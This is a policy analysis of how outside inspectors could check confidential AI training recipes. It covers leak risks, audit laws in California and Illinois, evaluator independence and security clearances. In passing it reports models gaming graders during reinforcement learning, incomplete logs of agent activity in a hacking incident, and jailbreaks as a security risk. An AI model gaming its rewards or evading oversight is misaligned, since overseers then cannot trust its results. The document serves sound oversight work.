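# Vetting, liability and revolving-door risk for inspectors of confidential AI training

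## What inspectors of a training run see and how it can leak

Companies that train large AI models keep most of their training methods secret, which makes any rule about training hard to check. A government might, for example, let developers build AI tools, which do a bounded job at a person's request, but forbid autonomous general agents, which carry out long and varied tasks by themselves. Nobody can confirm from a company's public statements that it obeys such a rule, and testing the finished model is less conclusive than one might expect. Someone from outside the company therefore has to examine how it trained the model.

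That person is an inspector, who may be an official, an auditor, a professional evaluator or an academic. Some inspectors would work as embedded assessors, inside the developer for weeks or months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this arrangement in 2026. Embedded or not, inspectors learn things a rival would pay for. How to vet them and how to respond to a leak depend on what they see.

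### What a training recipe contains

A training recipe is the set of choices that produce a model: the data mixture, the order of the training stages, the tasks and rewards, the settings, and whatever the team tried and abandoned. Few developers publish one in full. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a complete recipe from Amazon for the later part of training, and note that the details another team would need are usually the ones developers disclose least.

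Their recipe has eight stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate about nine million worked examples from 17 public datasets. The other seven use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The early reinforcement learning stages cover reasoning, coding and following instructions. The next three are agentic, which means they reward the model for completing long tasks by acting on its own with tools. One covers general tool use, one software work and one web search. The last stage tunes the model to human preferences.

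Much of a training recipe's value lies in choices that take one line to state, so a person could remember them and take them to a competitor without copying a document. For example, Chang and colleagues first ran the stages whose rewards are hard to cheat, then those with softer, judged rewards, so that the model spent less time training against a score it could game. They also dropped problems that the model already solved and, in most stages, those it never solved.

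An inspector who wants to know whether a developer used agentic reinforcement learning has to read at this level of detail, because stage names and the model's behaviour are not reliable evidence. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe in which every reinforcement-learning stage trained instruction following, human preference and agentic tool use together, so no stage had a label that would have given the answer. For *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an existing open model on 100,000 examples, using supervised fine-tuning alone, and it got the best average score on seven agentic benchmarks among comparable models with open data. A model that acts like an agent may therefore never have gone through agentic reinforcement learning, and an inspector cannot find out by testing the finished model.

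Even a list of datasets can mislead. In the Amazon recipe, general agent examples made up 39.6% of the fine-tuning samples but only 14.2% of the tokens (fragments of text) on which the model trained. Proportions also change during training. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports raising the agentic share of fine-tuning tokens from 5.7% to 29.5% and then to 68.9% over three stages, all before reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that the larger model trained at an even earlier stage on 65.4 billion tokens of software-engineering material, including records of agents at work. Whoever drafts a rule would decide whether it covers these routes, but an inspector would need the data, the tasks and the rewards to apply either a narrow or a broad version.

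Rewards are the hardest part of a training run for outsiders to obtain. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), developers who release a research agent typically publish the model and its training data but not a reward specification that others could rerun.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things an outsider may receive: access to the model, information about it, and time. It defines three access levels. At AL1, the evaluator can query the model and gets minimal information. AL2 adds a partial view of the model's internals and substantial information. AL3 gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information.

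These levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities and are an awkward fit for checking a recipe, which requires information at the AL3 end of the scale but hardly any access to the model. The inspector never needs to handle the weights, the numbers set during training that anyone would need to copy the model outright. A developer could therefore share the information and withhold the weights, which would remove the most serious theft risk but still leave the recipe to protect.

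### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose a developer declares that it built a coding tool without agentic reinforcement learning, and an inspector comes to check. The 2026 embedded assessments examined agent monitoring and a hacking incident, not a training recipe, so what follows is a sketch of how a recipe inspection could work.

The developer first hands over a declared recipe that lists the stages in order, with the data and the reward for each. This tells the inspector what the developer claims, and the stage order is already of some use to a rival. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits from AAL-1 to AAL-4 by how much confidence they support. An audit that relies on company statements about training is at AAL-1, where auditors take those statements "largely at face value".

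Inspectors also see the configuration files, which hold the instructions for each run, and the logs of what happened. *Avalon-M1* (2026) illustrates how much work checking such logs can take. Its developers audited their own reinforcement-learning logs every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions a round across 147 environments (practice settings, each with its tasks and a grader). Each record held every tool result with its reward, every error and the reason the session ended. The developers searched for attempts to read the grader's files and for large clusters of identical scores, which usually meant that one constant answer earned that score. They also reconstructed the model's work in the three best sessions from each environment to see what it actually did.

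An inspector can answer the question fairly directly from records like these. If the logs show sessions with dozens of tool calls and a reward for finishing the job, the developer used agentic reinforcement learning, even if it calls the stage something else. But anyone who reads the logs also learns which tasks the developer built, which graders the model fooled and which runs the team stopped. The logs matter even when the developer is honest, because a run can depart from its plan. For example, Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic found a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's scratchpad reasoning in 8% of training episodes.

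Logs can also be incomplete. When METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations, investigated the incident at OpenAI, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. A developer could also leave out a whole run. Under the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-2 auditor could not detect this, despite seeing samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its computing power. Detecting an undisclosed run requires AAL-3, which involves continuous monitoring and a full account of computing use. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 would be feasible in early 2027 at the earliest.

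Inspectors interview staff about what the records don't explain, such as why a training stage comes where it does, or why an environment appears in March and is gone in April. Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as the details of a development process, from tacit knowledge, such as how engineers go about improving an agent's performance. Interviews convey both. Embedded assessors also overhear conversations and see screens outside their remit, and employees may tell them more informally than they would through official channels. Inspectors therefore learn why the developer trained the model as it did, which is easier to remember and reuse than the exact settings.

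Last, the inspector writes a finding, which may be a page long. It states whether the developer used agentic reinforcement learning in the runs examined, and with what degree of confidence. The public needs little more, and the developer can ask for sensitive details to be removed. The inspector now knows far more than that page contains. Writing the finding also takes judgement, because someone has to decide whether a search task with five tool calls counts as long, or whether a stage with a small share of agentic prompts counts as agentic.

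### Disclosure, knowledge transfer and softened findings

Three different harms can follow from such an inspection, and discussions of "leaks" and "conflicts of interest" often run them together.

Disclosure means confidential information reaches someone who should not have it, because the inspector sold it, published it or lost a laptop containing it. Knowledge transfer means the inspector later works for another developer and uses what they remember, whether or not they took any documents. A softened finding means the inspector is lenient with the developer in the hope of a job there. This leaks nothing, but it gives the public a wrong answer.

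The fullest list of the security risks is in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The seven risks are model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, jailbreaks and other safety bypasses, accidental exposure, credential compromise (stolen log-ins) and access persistence (log-ins that still work after the job ends). The paper treats weaponisation, the use of a model to do real-world harm, as a possible outcome.

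Hurel and colleagues use "capability reconstruction" to mean an adversary learning enough of a model's recipe (its training methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques) to replicate the model or build a similar one. They rate this risk high for anyone with access to training data, and they give accidental exposure the same rating. In one of their examples, a contractor accidentally exposed part of a recipe by leaving a folder open to the public. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. A recipe could also leak through log-ins that are stolen or that stay active after they are no longer needed. Model theft, manipulation and jailbreaks mainly concern the model itself, though knowledge of a training pipeline can help someone plant bad data in it.

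These ratings are expert judgement, not counts of incidents, and the study calls them indicative. They drew on 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project and has recipes of its own to protect, so the severity ratings should be read with some caution, although the study argues for outside access. The study's scope also leaves out government regulators. More importantly here, the list has no category for a softened finding, and it deals poorly with knowledge transfer, because a former inspector who remembers something useful is hardly an "adversary" and the case involves no accident.

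The safeguards on offer act on different harms.

| Safeguard | Disclosure | Knowledge transfer | Softened finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-owned laptops, access logs, checks on material leaving the site | Strong effect | Stops files, not memory | None |
| Access only to what the question requires | Strong effect | Leaves less to remember | None, and too little access weakens the finding |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Deters | Applies on paper, but breaches are hard to prove | None |
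| Bar on jobs at the inspected developer | None | None | Strong effect |
| Bar on jobs at rival developers | Little | Delays it | None |
| Payment from a source other than the developer | None | None | Some effect |

Most revolving-door rules, which govern movement between inspecting bodies and industry, are meant to stop inspectors from softening their findings. Charnock and colleagues cite two from American finance. Certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff must wait as long before taking a senior financial post at a client. Neither rule, as they describe it, stops an examiner or auditor from immediately joining a competitor of the bank or client. Charnock and colleagues invoke the bank rule to support a waiting period before evaluators join a developer's rivals. The rule is a fair precedent for a waiting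 period, but it restricts moves to the supervised bank rather than to its rivals. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend likewise cover people moving between auditors and the companies they audit. The RUSI study's controls against capability reconstruction include "IP non-compete clauses", the only entry that seems to cover a later job, but the study does not specify how long the clauses should last or whom they should bind.

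### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an inspector spends six weeks at Developer A, works only on A's laptops, takes no notes home and writes an accurate finding. The inspector still remembers two of A's research results. A's engineers spent four months rewarding the model for each intermediate step of long tasks, and gave up because it learned to pad its work with pointless steps. They also found that gradually raising the share of agentic examples during fine-tuning worked better than mixing them in evenly from the start.

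Nine months later the inspector joins Developer B. In a planning meeting someone proposes step-by-step rewards, and the former inspector says that would not be their first choice. B tries something else. A month later the former inspector suggests testing a gradual data schedule, and B's own experiment confirms that it works.

A has almost no way of finding out. The inspector took no files, so the access logs contain nothing suspicious. The inspector's knowledge of the failed method spared B an experiment, and an experiment that was never run leaves no trace. The data schedule does leave a trace, but B can explain it by pointing to its own test results and to the published *Nanbeige4.2-3B* recipe, which did something similar. The former inspector may not know whether the hunch came from A, the literature or general experience. B's recipe is also confidential, like A's, so A cannot see it.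 Trade-secret law can cover remembered information, but A would first need grounds to suspect that someone had used it.

None of these studies measures how often this happens or how much harm it does. Published recipes reduce the harm, since a rival gains nothing from learning a method that Amazon or NVIDIA has already published. Failed experiments are published less often, so an inspector's memory of them is more valuable to a rival. Developers face the same risk from their own staff. Charnock and colleagues point out that engineers may be able to move directly to a competitor, so an inspector under strong restrictions could in some respects pose less risk than an employee. This comparison holds best for an inspector who visits only one company. An inspector who reviews several in turn could carry tacit knowledge between them without changing jobs, as Charnock and colleagues warned in their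 January paper on access levels, and a bar on later employment would not prevent that.

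## Who could do the inspecting

A government that wanted training recipes checked could use its own technical institute, accredited audit firms, non-profit evaluators or academics. None of them has much experience of this work, because outside assessors have mostly tested finished models or reviewed safety documents. How much confidential knowledge an inspector could take from one developer to another depends partly on who employs them. An official at a national institute might see every leading developer's recipe within a year, while a professor brought in for a single case would see one.

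### Government institutes

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document how they trained them, including the methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand these documents. If they don't settle whether a company complies, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this, but they must be independent of every AI provider. The Act has no rule against agentic reinforcement learning, so the Office could not use these powers to enforce one. They are still probably the closest thing in current law to a public authority's right to read a training recipe.

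The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute inside a ministry in 2023, without a statute or any such powers. It has tested models that developers agreed to share. This works as long as companies are willing, but a developer with an undeclared training run would have good reason to be less willing.

The American institute also began without a statute. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Under Biden, leading developers agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it.

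In November 2026 Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that the US centre for AI safety had become unsettled (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). A new director lost the job within days in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress started asking why. Burke also wrote that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

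The claim about the White House comes from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, and the story gives no example of a finding that anyone changed under pressure. The story is therefore evidence that the centre is poorly protected from pressure, not that it has produced a false result. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which could happen even if officials did interfere with its findings.

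An informal line to the White House would create two risks for recipe inspections. An administration that wanted a particular developer cleared could pressure an institute that has no permanent head and does not regularly publish, and outsiders would struggle to notice. More people could also learn about a recipe.

Even if the centre were fully independent, its budget would limit what it could do. Its $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. If a specialist cost $250,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 40 people, who would have to cover testing and standards as well as any inspections. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises capacity as a central worry in its critique of a plan to require evaluation by the centre before each release. Under that plan, a developer could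 release its model if the centre missed a deadline, so a centre with too few staff to finish on time could not hold up the release.

The same critique makes a good argument for public inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. A public institute doesn't rely on developers for business, and one team could apply the same definition of agentic training to every company. The argument about speed still looks reasonable, but Burke's report, five months later, makes the argument about independence harder to accept for the United States in particular.

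Several members of Congress want to give government inspection a firmer legal basis. A June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would formally establish the American centre within the Commerce Department, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or rename, but would not by itself make it independent, because it would still answer to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee. Congress would probably have to add protections for its independence, such as a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish.

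The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, comes closer to the inspections at issue here. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators on site could see configuration files and logs as they accumulate, which would help with undeclared runs. They would also be embedded assessors with public authority, so the bill's value would depend heavily on its rules for who vets them, how long each one stays at a company, and whether the same person may move on to a rival's office.

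That last choice matters because the main secrecy problem with any government institute is the number of developers whose secrets its staff could learn. They could compare what each of the five developers tried and abandoned, which no developer can do. If a staff member later joined one of the developers, that developer would gain knowledge of its four rivals' work.

### Audit firms and the California laws

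Audit firms could spread the work across several employers. California has begun to build a recognised profession of AI auditors through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, opposed them, arguing that a separate Californian regime could fragment regulation while national and international standards were still developing.

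California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029 (enacted text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so a recipe inspection would count only if a state law contained a rule about training. An inspector enforcing a federal ban on autonomous general agents would presumably fall outside the scheme.

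To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and files its name, contact details, certifications and a list of the state laws under which it audits. It also files a description of its services in at most 500 words and a standard operating procedure, which must name the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about accuracy. The agency then issues a registration number and publishes the entry with a statement that the state does not endorse the auditor. The law does not require the agency to check anyone's competence or background first. In this respect, registration is weaker than accreditation, which usually means that a recognised body has checked the applicant.

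The main requirements of AB 1405 apply after an auditor registers. A registered auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though ordinary payment for the audit does not count. It may not audit its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company in a role materially involved in the subject of the audit. The team must together have the specialised expertise the audit requires. The law restricts job talks with the audited company during the audit, but it has no rule about later jobs with that company's competitors.

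Two features of the law seem awkward for developers. Auditors must keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years, so material drawn from a training recipe could remain in an audit firm's files long after the inspection. Earlier versions of the law also barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but legislators dropped that clause. A developer would have to secure confidentiality by contract, unless the agency added a confidentiality rule under its power to set further professional standards.

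Anyone can start the removal process by reporting misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. A violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the register and referring the case to the state's Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Losing the right to sell audits would be a severe sanction for a one-person firm but would hurt a large consultancy with many other lines of business less. The law does not set a sum that an auditor must pay for a leak.

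Licensed accountants still have to register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and the contents of audit reports if they follow their profession's standards. If the agency concludes that an accountant broke the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures and reports back. The advantages are that accountants have a long-established code that covers client confidentiality and a board that can revoke their licences. But accountants are also exempt from the requirement for specialised expertise. They have a general duty of professional competence instead, which includes no guidance on how to tell a software-engineering environment from an ordinary coding exercise.

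The other law, SB 813, is closer to accreditation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant must show its qualifications and submit its proposed methods, metrics and technologies, with enough documentation for the agency to check its claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant has staff with enough technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is free of control by the company it would assess. An IVO may take market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

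SB 813 also requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor record-keeping, failure to follow standards, conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity, and cybersecurity lapses. The cybersecurity provision would let the agency act against an IVO that left a training recipe on an unprotected server. Each IVO must also report every year on changes to its funding and governance that affect its independence, which should make it easier to notice when a new donor has ties to a developer.

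Neither law requires an audit. SB 813 explicitly allows developers to operate in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing a covered audit. An earlier version would have created a commission to write safety standards, but the sponsors removed it in August. BSA welcomed that change but still called a state framework for IVOs premature. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the result as a voluntary framework, which means a developer with something to conceal can decline to take part.

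*SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists four earlier bills in the state whose drafts would have required independent audits. None became law with that requirement intact. Industry groups opposing AB 1405 told legislators that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures, no rules of conduct and too few resources. Their opposition gave them a reason to describe the field as immature, and the two laws supply some of what they said was missing. But their point about resources still stands, because creating a register does not train people to read reinforcement-learning logs.

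### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois requires audits under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From 1 January 2028, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year if it trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

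The law gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to review them on its premises and keep them confidential, and may restrict note-taking, copying, and keeping or removing material. These controls do little to stop auditors from remembering what they saw, and a strict ban on notes could weaken a finding if the auditor had to compare thousands of training sessions.

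The auditor's report must name everyone involved in the audit and describe their conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Naming the individuals creates a public record that people could use to check later job moves.

An Illinois auditor might not see a training recipe, however. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for a published safety framework, which sets out how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The auditor would need training records mainly where the developer made commitments about training in that framework. Illinois also keeps no register of auditors. The audit provisions let the developer choose its auditor and do not limit how many competing developers one auditor may serve.

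That omission matters because the market is so small. If four firms were competent to audit five developers, at least one firm would see two rivals' secrets. If the state later made developers change auditors every few years, to stop them becoming too close, each firm would gradually see more developers' secrets. Leakage between clients of the same audit firm is an old worry in finance, and it would arise here with far fewer clients to keep apart.

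A federal version might look similar. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have the American centre license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict rules, and suspend or revoke licences. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it timely access to staff and unredacted records. This would combine licensing with mandatory audits, which neither state has done. But CAISSI, in its present condition, would decide who is independent enough to hold a licence.

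Audit firms already know how to plan an inspection, document it, have a colleague review it and sign the result. They also have reputations and assets to lose. But the developer selects and pays them, so a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even when payment does not depend on this year's result. Few audit firms are likely to employ many people who have trained a frontier model.

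### Non-profit evaluators and the dispute over their ties

Many of the people with relevant technical skills work at non-profit evaluators. The best known is METR, which took part in the investigation of the hacking incident at OpenAI. These organisations have no legal right of entry, so they get access by agreement with the developer. Their funding comes largely from philanthropy.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that by September 2026 some White House officials and AI executives saw the existing evaluation groups as too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics had also singled out individuals at METR, one of these groups, for links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put large sums into AI safety.

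Some of the ties are personal. A lead outside investigator of the OpenAI incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Another person had just left Anthropic to work at METR. METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials argued that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to judge what its models can do.

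In November, Bak-Coleman (2026) made a broader criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. The Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had published an open letter on the conditions for embedded evaluation. The letter calls for evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman argues that, with a few exceptions, the Forum's members belong to one network of funders and staff, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help create evaluation groups, and people move freely among all three. His examples include the chief executive of Guidelight, a member organisation, who was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and then worked at a philanthropy linked to effective altruism.

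Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable person outside METR would have materially less trust in an assessment after reading the full details. He imagines oil companies in place of AI developers, with a friendly charity between them and an environmental monitor. Most readers would distrust that monitor, and he sees no reason why a non-profit in the middle should reassure them more when the subject is AI.

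The ties are hard to dispute, though Bak-Coleman notes that he used AI extensively to map them and asks readers to report errors. He does not cite a case in which the ties changed a finding, and he says his argument concerns structure and public trust more than any individual's conduct. The oil comparison also assumes that the funders want leniency. Many donors in this network support AI safety because they fear the technology, and some of METR's critics in Washington seem to worry that it is alarmist rather than too lenient. Reassuring readers who think METR is too close to OpenAI would require quite different remedies from reassuring those who think it is too hostile to AI.

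METR's reply answers only part of this. Refusing developers' money removes the most direct reason to soften a finding, which puts METR in a better position than an audit firm that a developer hires and pays. But it does not address donors who hold stakes in developers. These stakes create a further problem when an evaluator inspects a training recipe, one the dispute has largely overlooked. If a donor with shares in Developer B funded an evaluator that inspects Developer A, the evaluator's staff would hold A's secrets while depending on someone who would profit if B caught up. Nothing in either account suggests that this has happened, but A would have fair reason to ask who an evaluator's donors are, as well as who its clients are.

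The pool of experts is small, so a rule that excluded everyone with a past job, a spouse or a major donor connected to a frontier developer might leave nobody able to do the work. The small pool also makes it quite likely that an inspector's next job will be at a developer, which raises the risk of knowledge transfer. Funding is a separate problem from individual conflicts of interest, and it is easier to change. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has itself suggested paying evaluators with government money or from a shared fund, so that they don't depend financially on any one developer.

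Curi lists some alternatives that were circulating in September. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI complained that many evaluations measure only performance. Such a contractor would have experience of sensitive work and few ties to AI philanthropy, but it also sells services and would need the same scarce specialists. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review one another's models. That would be close to the worst arrangement for inspecting a training recipe, because the inspector would already work for a competitor.

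### Academic experts

Using professors and university researchers would in some ways resolve the complaint about ties, because their university pays them regardless of what they find. Legal routes also exist, since SB 813 includes academic institutions and non-profits in its definition of an AI auditor and the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts. But an academic would typically work on one case at a time and might see only one or two developers' recipes in a career, which limits how much they could compare.

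Academic researchers have the right background for part of the task. Someone who studies reward design can quickly judge whether a training stage rewards a model for finishing long tasks by itself. How a company runs training at the largest scale is harder to learn at a university, and published recipes cover only part of it. Reviewing training logs also takes sustained work, and a researcher with students and teaching cannot easily spend weeks in a developer's office.

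Academic careers also reward publication. An inspector who learned why a promising method fails would have to keep a publishable finding secret while colleagues spent months rediscovering it. Even if the inspector didn't intend to leak anything, the knowledge would influence which projects they started and how they advised doctoral students, some of whom will go on to work for developers.

Outside experts also change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should implement its existing frontier AI law, credits 18 writers and advisers from universities, think tanks and elsewhere. By the time it appeared in November, one had moved to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Two others now work at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. The sample is tiny and consists mostly of policy specialists, so the proportion means little, and taking such a job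 is no sign of bias. But the moves suggest that an expert whom a government counts as independent may have a different employer within months.

### What a mixed team would solve

The candidates have different weaknesses, as the table shows. The entries on competence and on the number of developers are judgements about the roughly five companies at the frontier.

| | Government institutes | Audit firms | Non-profit evaluators | Academic experts |
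|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Strong in the EU; largely voluntary access in the UK and US | Compulsory audits in Illinois from 2028; registration in California from 2029 | Agreement with the developer; may qualify under the state laws | EU appointment, or through an institute or auditor |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The developer | Mainly philanthropy | Universities, or whoever appoints them |
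| Competence | Good at testing models; depends on budget | Good at procedure; thin on AI training | Strong on AI, less practised at formal audit | Strong on methods, weaker on training at scale |
| Staffing | CAISSI very small; UK institute much better funded | Large firms, few specialists | Small teams from a shared pool | Individuals, usually part-time |
| Rival developers seen | Potentially all | Probably several | Probably several | One or two |
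| Strongest case for | Needs no developer's custom | Established discipline and assets to lose | Has the scarce skills | Salary does not depend on the finding |
| Strongest case against | Political pressure; sees every recipe | Developer chooses and pays | Ties to developers and their investors | Publication incentives, little time |

A team drawn from several of them could do better than any one. A public official could lead the team, use a legal power of entry and sign the finding. One or two technical specialists from a non-profit or a university would read the logs and reward definitions. An audit firm would check whether the developer's list of training runs is complete by comparing it with the developer's records of computing power. The public body would pay all of them, so that nobody depended on the developer for the next contract. EU law already provides for part of this arrangement,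 since the Commission can send outside experts under its own authority.

Such a team would guard fairly well against softened findings. A developer trying to win over the inspectors would have to influence people with different employers and career plans, and a specialist who disagreed with a politically convenient conclusion could record a dissent. The team would also ease the skills shortage, because the official and the accountant would not need to be experts in reinforcement learning.

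The team could also limit knowledge transfer by dividing the material. The accountant needs the dates and computing use of each run but no reward definitions. The specialist needs the rewards and a sample of sessions, but probably not the record of abandoned experiments unless one of them might have broken the rule. The official, who would visit every developer, could work mostly from the others' conclusions. Specialists would see the most detail, but each would visit the fewest companies. With around five developers, this might take five or more specialists, which is a lot for a pool that everyone agrees is small.

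Dividing the work brings more people into the building, which means more laptops to lose and more employers with an interest in what their staff have learned. An evasive developer could also exploit the gaps between inspectors, for instance by giving the accountant a run labelled as ordinary coding practice and relying on the specialist never to sample it. At least one person would therefore need the right to look at everything when the findings did not fit together, and that person would need the strictest vetting.

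## Security clearances, conflict checks and the developer's right to object

The strictest vetting that most governments offer is for a security clearance, which allows a person to see classified information after a background investigation. Requiring a clearance is an obvious step for an inspector who sees a whole training recipe. Clearance investigators look mainly for disloyalty, dishonesty and weaknesses that a hostile party could exploit. They don't try to find out whether the applicant hopes to join a rival developer, so a conflict-of-interest check should cover that. The developer will probably also want a chance to object to particular inspectors.

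### How the United States clears people

Applicants for an American security clearance need a government agency, or a contractor already approved for classified work, to sponsor them for a particular job. They then complete a long questionnaire, for decades the Standard Form 86. It covers about ten years of homes and jobs, along with foreign relatives and contacts, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental health history.

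Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), compare the answers with police, credit and other records. For a Secret clearance, which covers information whose disclosure could seriously damage national security, they rely largely on those records. For a Top Secret clearance, where the damage could be exceptionally grave, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as former colleagues and neighbours.

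An adjudicator then weighs the file against 13 guidelines, which include allegiance, foreign influence, finances, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. An old debt or a past arrest does not automatically disqualify someone, because the adjudicator considers the whole person. Anyone who passes signs a secrecy agreement and still sees only what the job requires. The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years, but it retired those reviews at the end of June 2026, according to *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)*, an official progress report. It now relies on continuous automated checks of records.

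A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances. The investigation takes 97 of those days and the decision 126. For a Secret clearance, the investigation takes 59 days and the decision 117. These averages cover all cases, whereas older figures usually covered only the fastest 90%. On that measure, *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* gives 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret.

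The investigations themselves have become faster. *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* shows the time for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, falling from 157 days to 60. But GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the whole process for new Top Secret clearances took longer each year from 2022 to 2025. In another review, GAO found errors in the agencies' timeliness statistics, including a miscalculation by DCSA, so all these numbers are somewhat rough.

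Waiting for new clearances could delay urgent inspections by months. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the hacking incident at OpenAI, records that the investigators reached an agreement with the company on 29 July 2026 and started work there that evening. If they had first needed new Top Secret clearances, the average processing time would have delayed their arrival until around the end of March 2027. A government that wanted cleared inspectors would therefore have to clear a pool of them before it knew which cases they would handle.

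A citizenship requirement would shrink that pool further. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance, although a non-citizen with rare skills can sometimes get limited access to specific information, up to Secret. American AI companies and universities recruit heavily from abroad, so the rule would exclude many of the people best able to read a reward specification, who could include researchers employed to design developers' training recipes.

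The US government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which does not include a private company's training recipe. A clearance would therefore test an inspector's character but would not by itself bring the recipe under the laws that protect classified information.

### How Britain clears people

In Britain, UK Security Vetting, a government service, carries out the checks. The two levels most relevant to inspectors are Security Check (SC), for regular access to SECRET material, and Developed Vetting (DV), for regular access to TOP SECRET material. An SC applicant completes a questionnaire, and officials check criminal, credit and MI5 records. DV adds a close review of the applicant's finances, a long interview about their private life, and interviews with referees.

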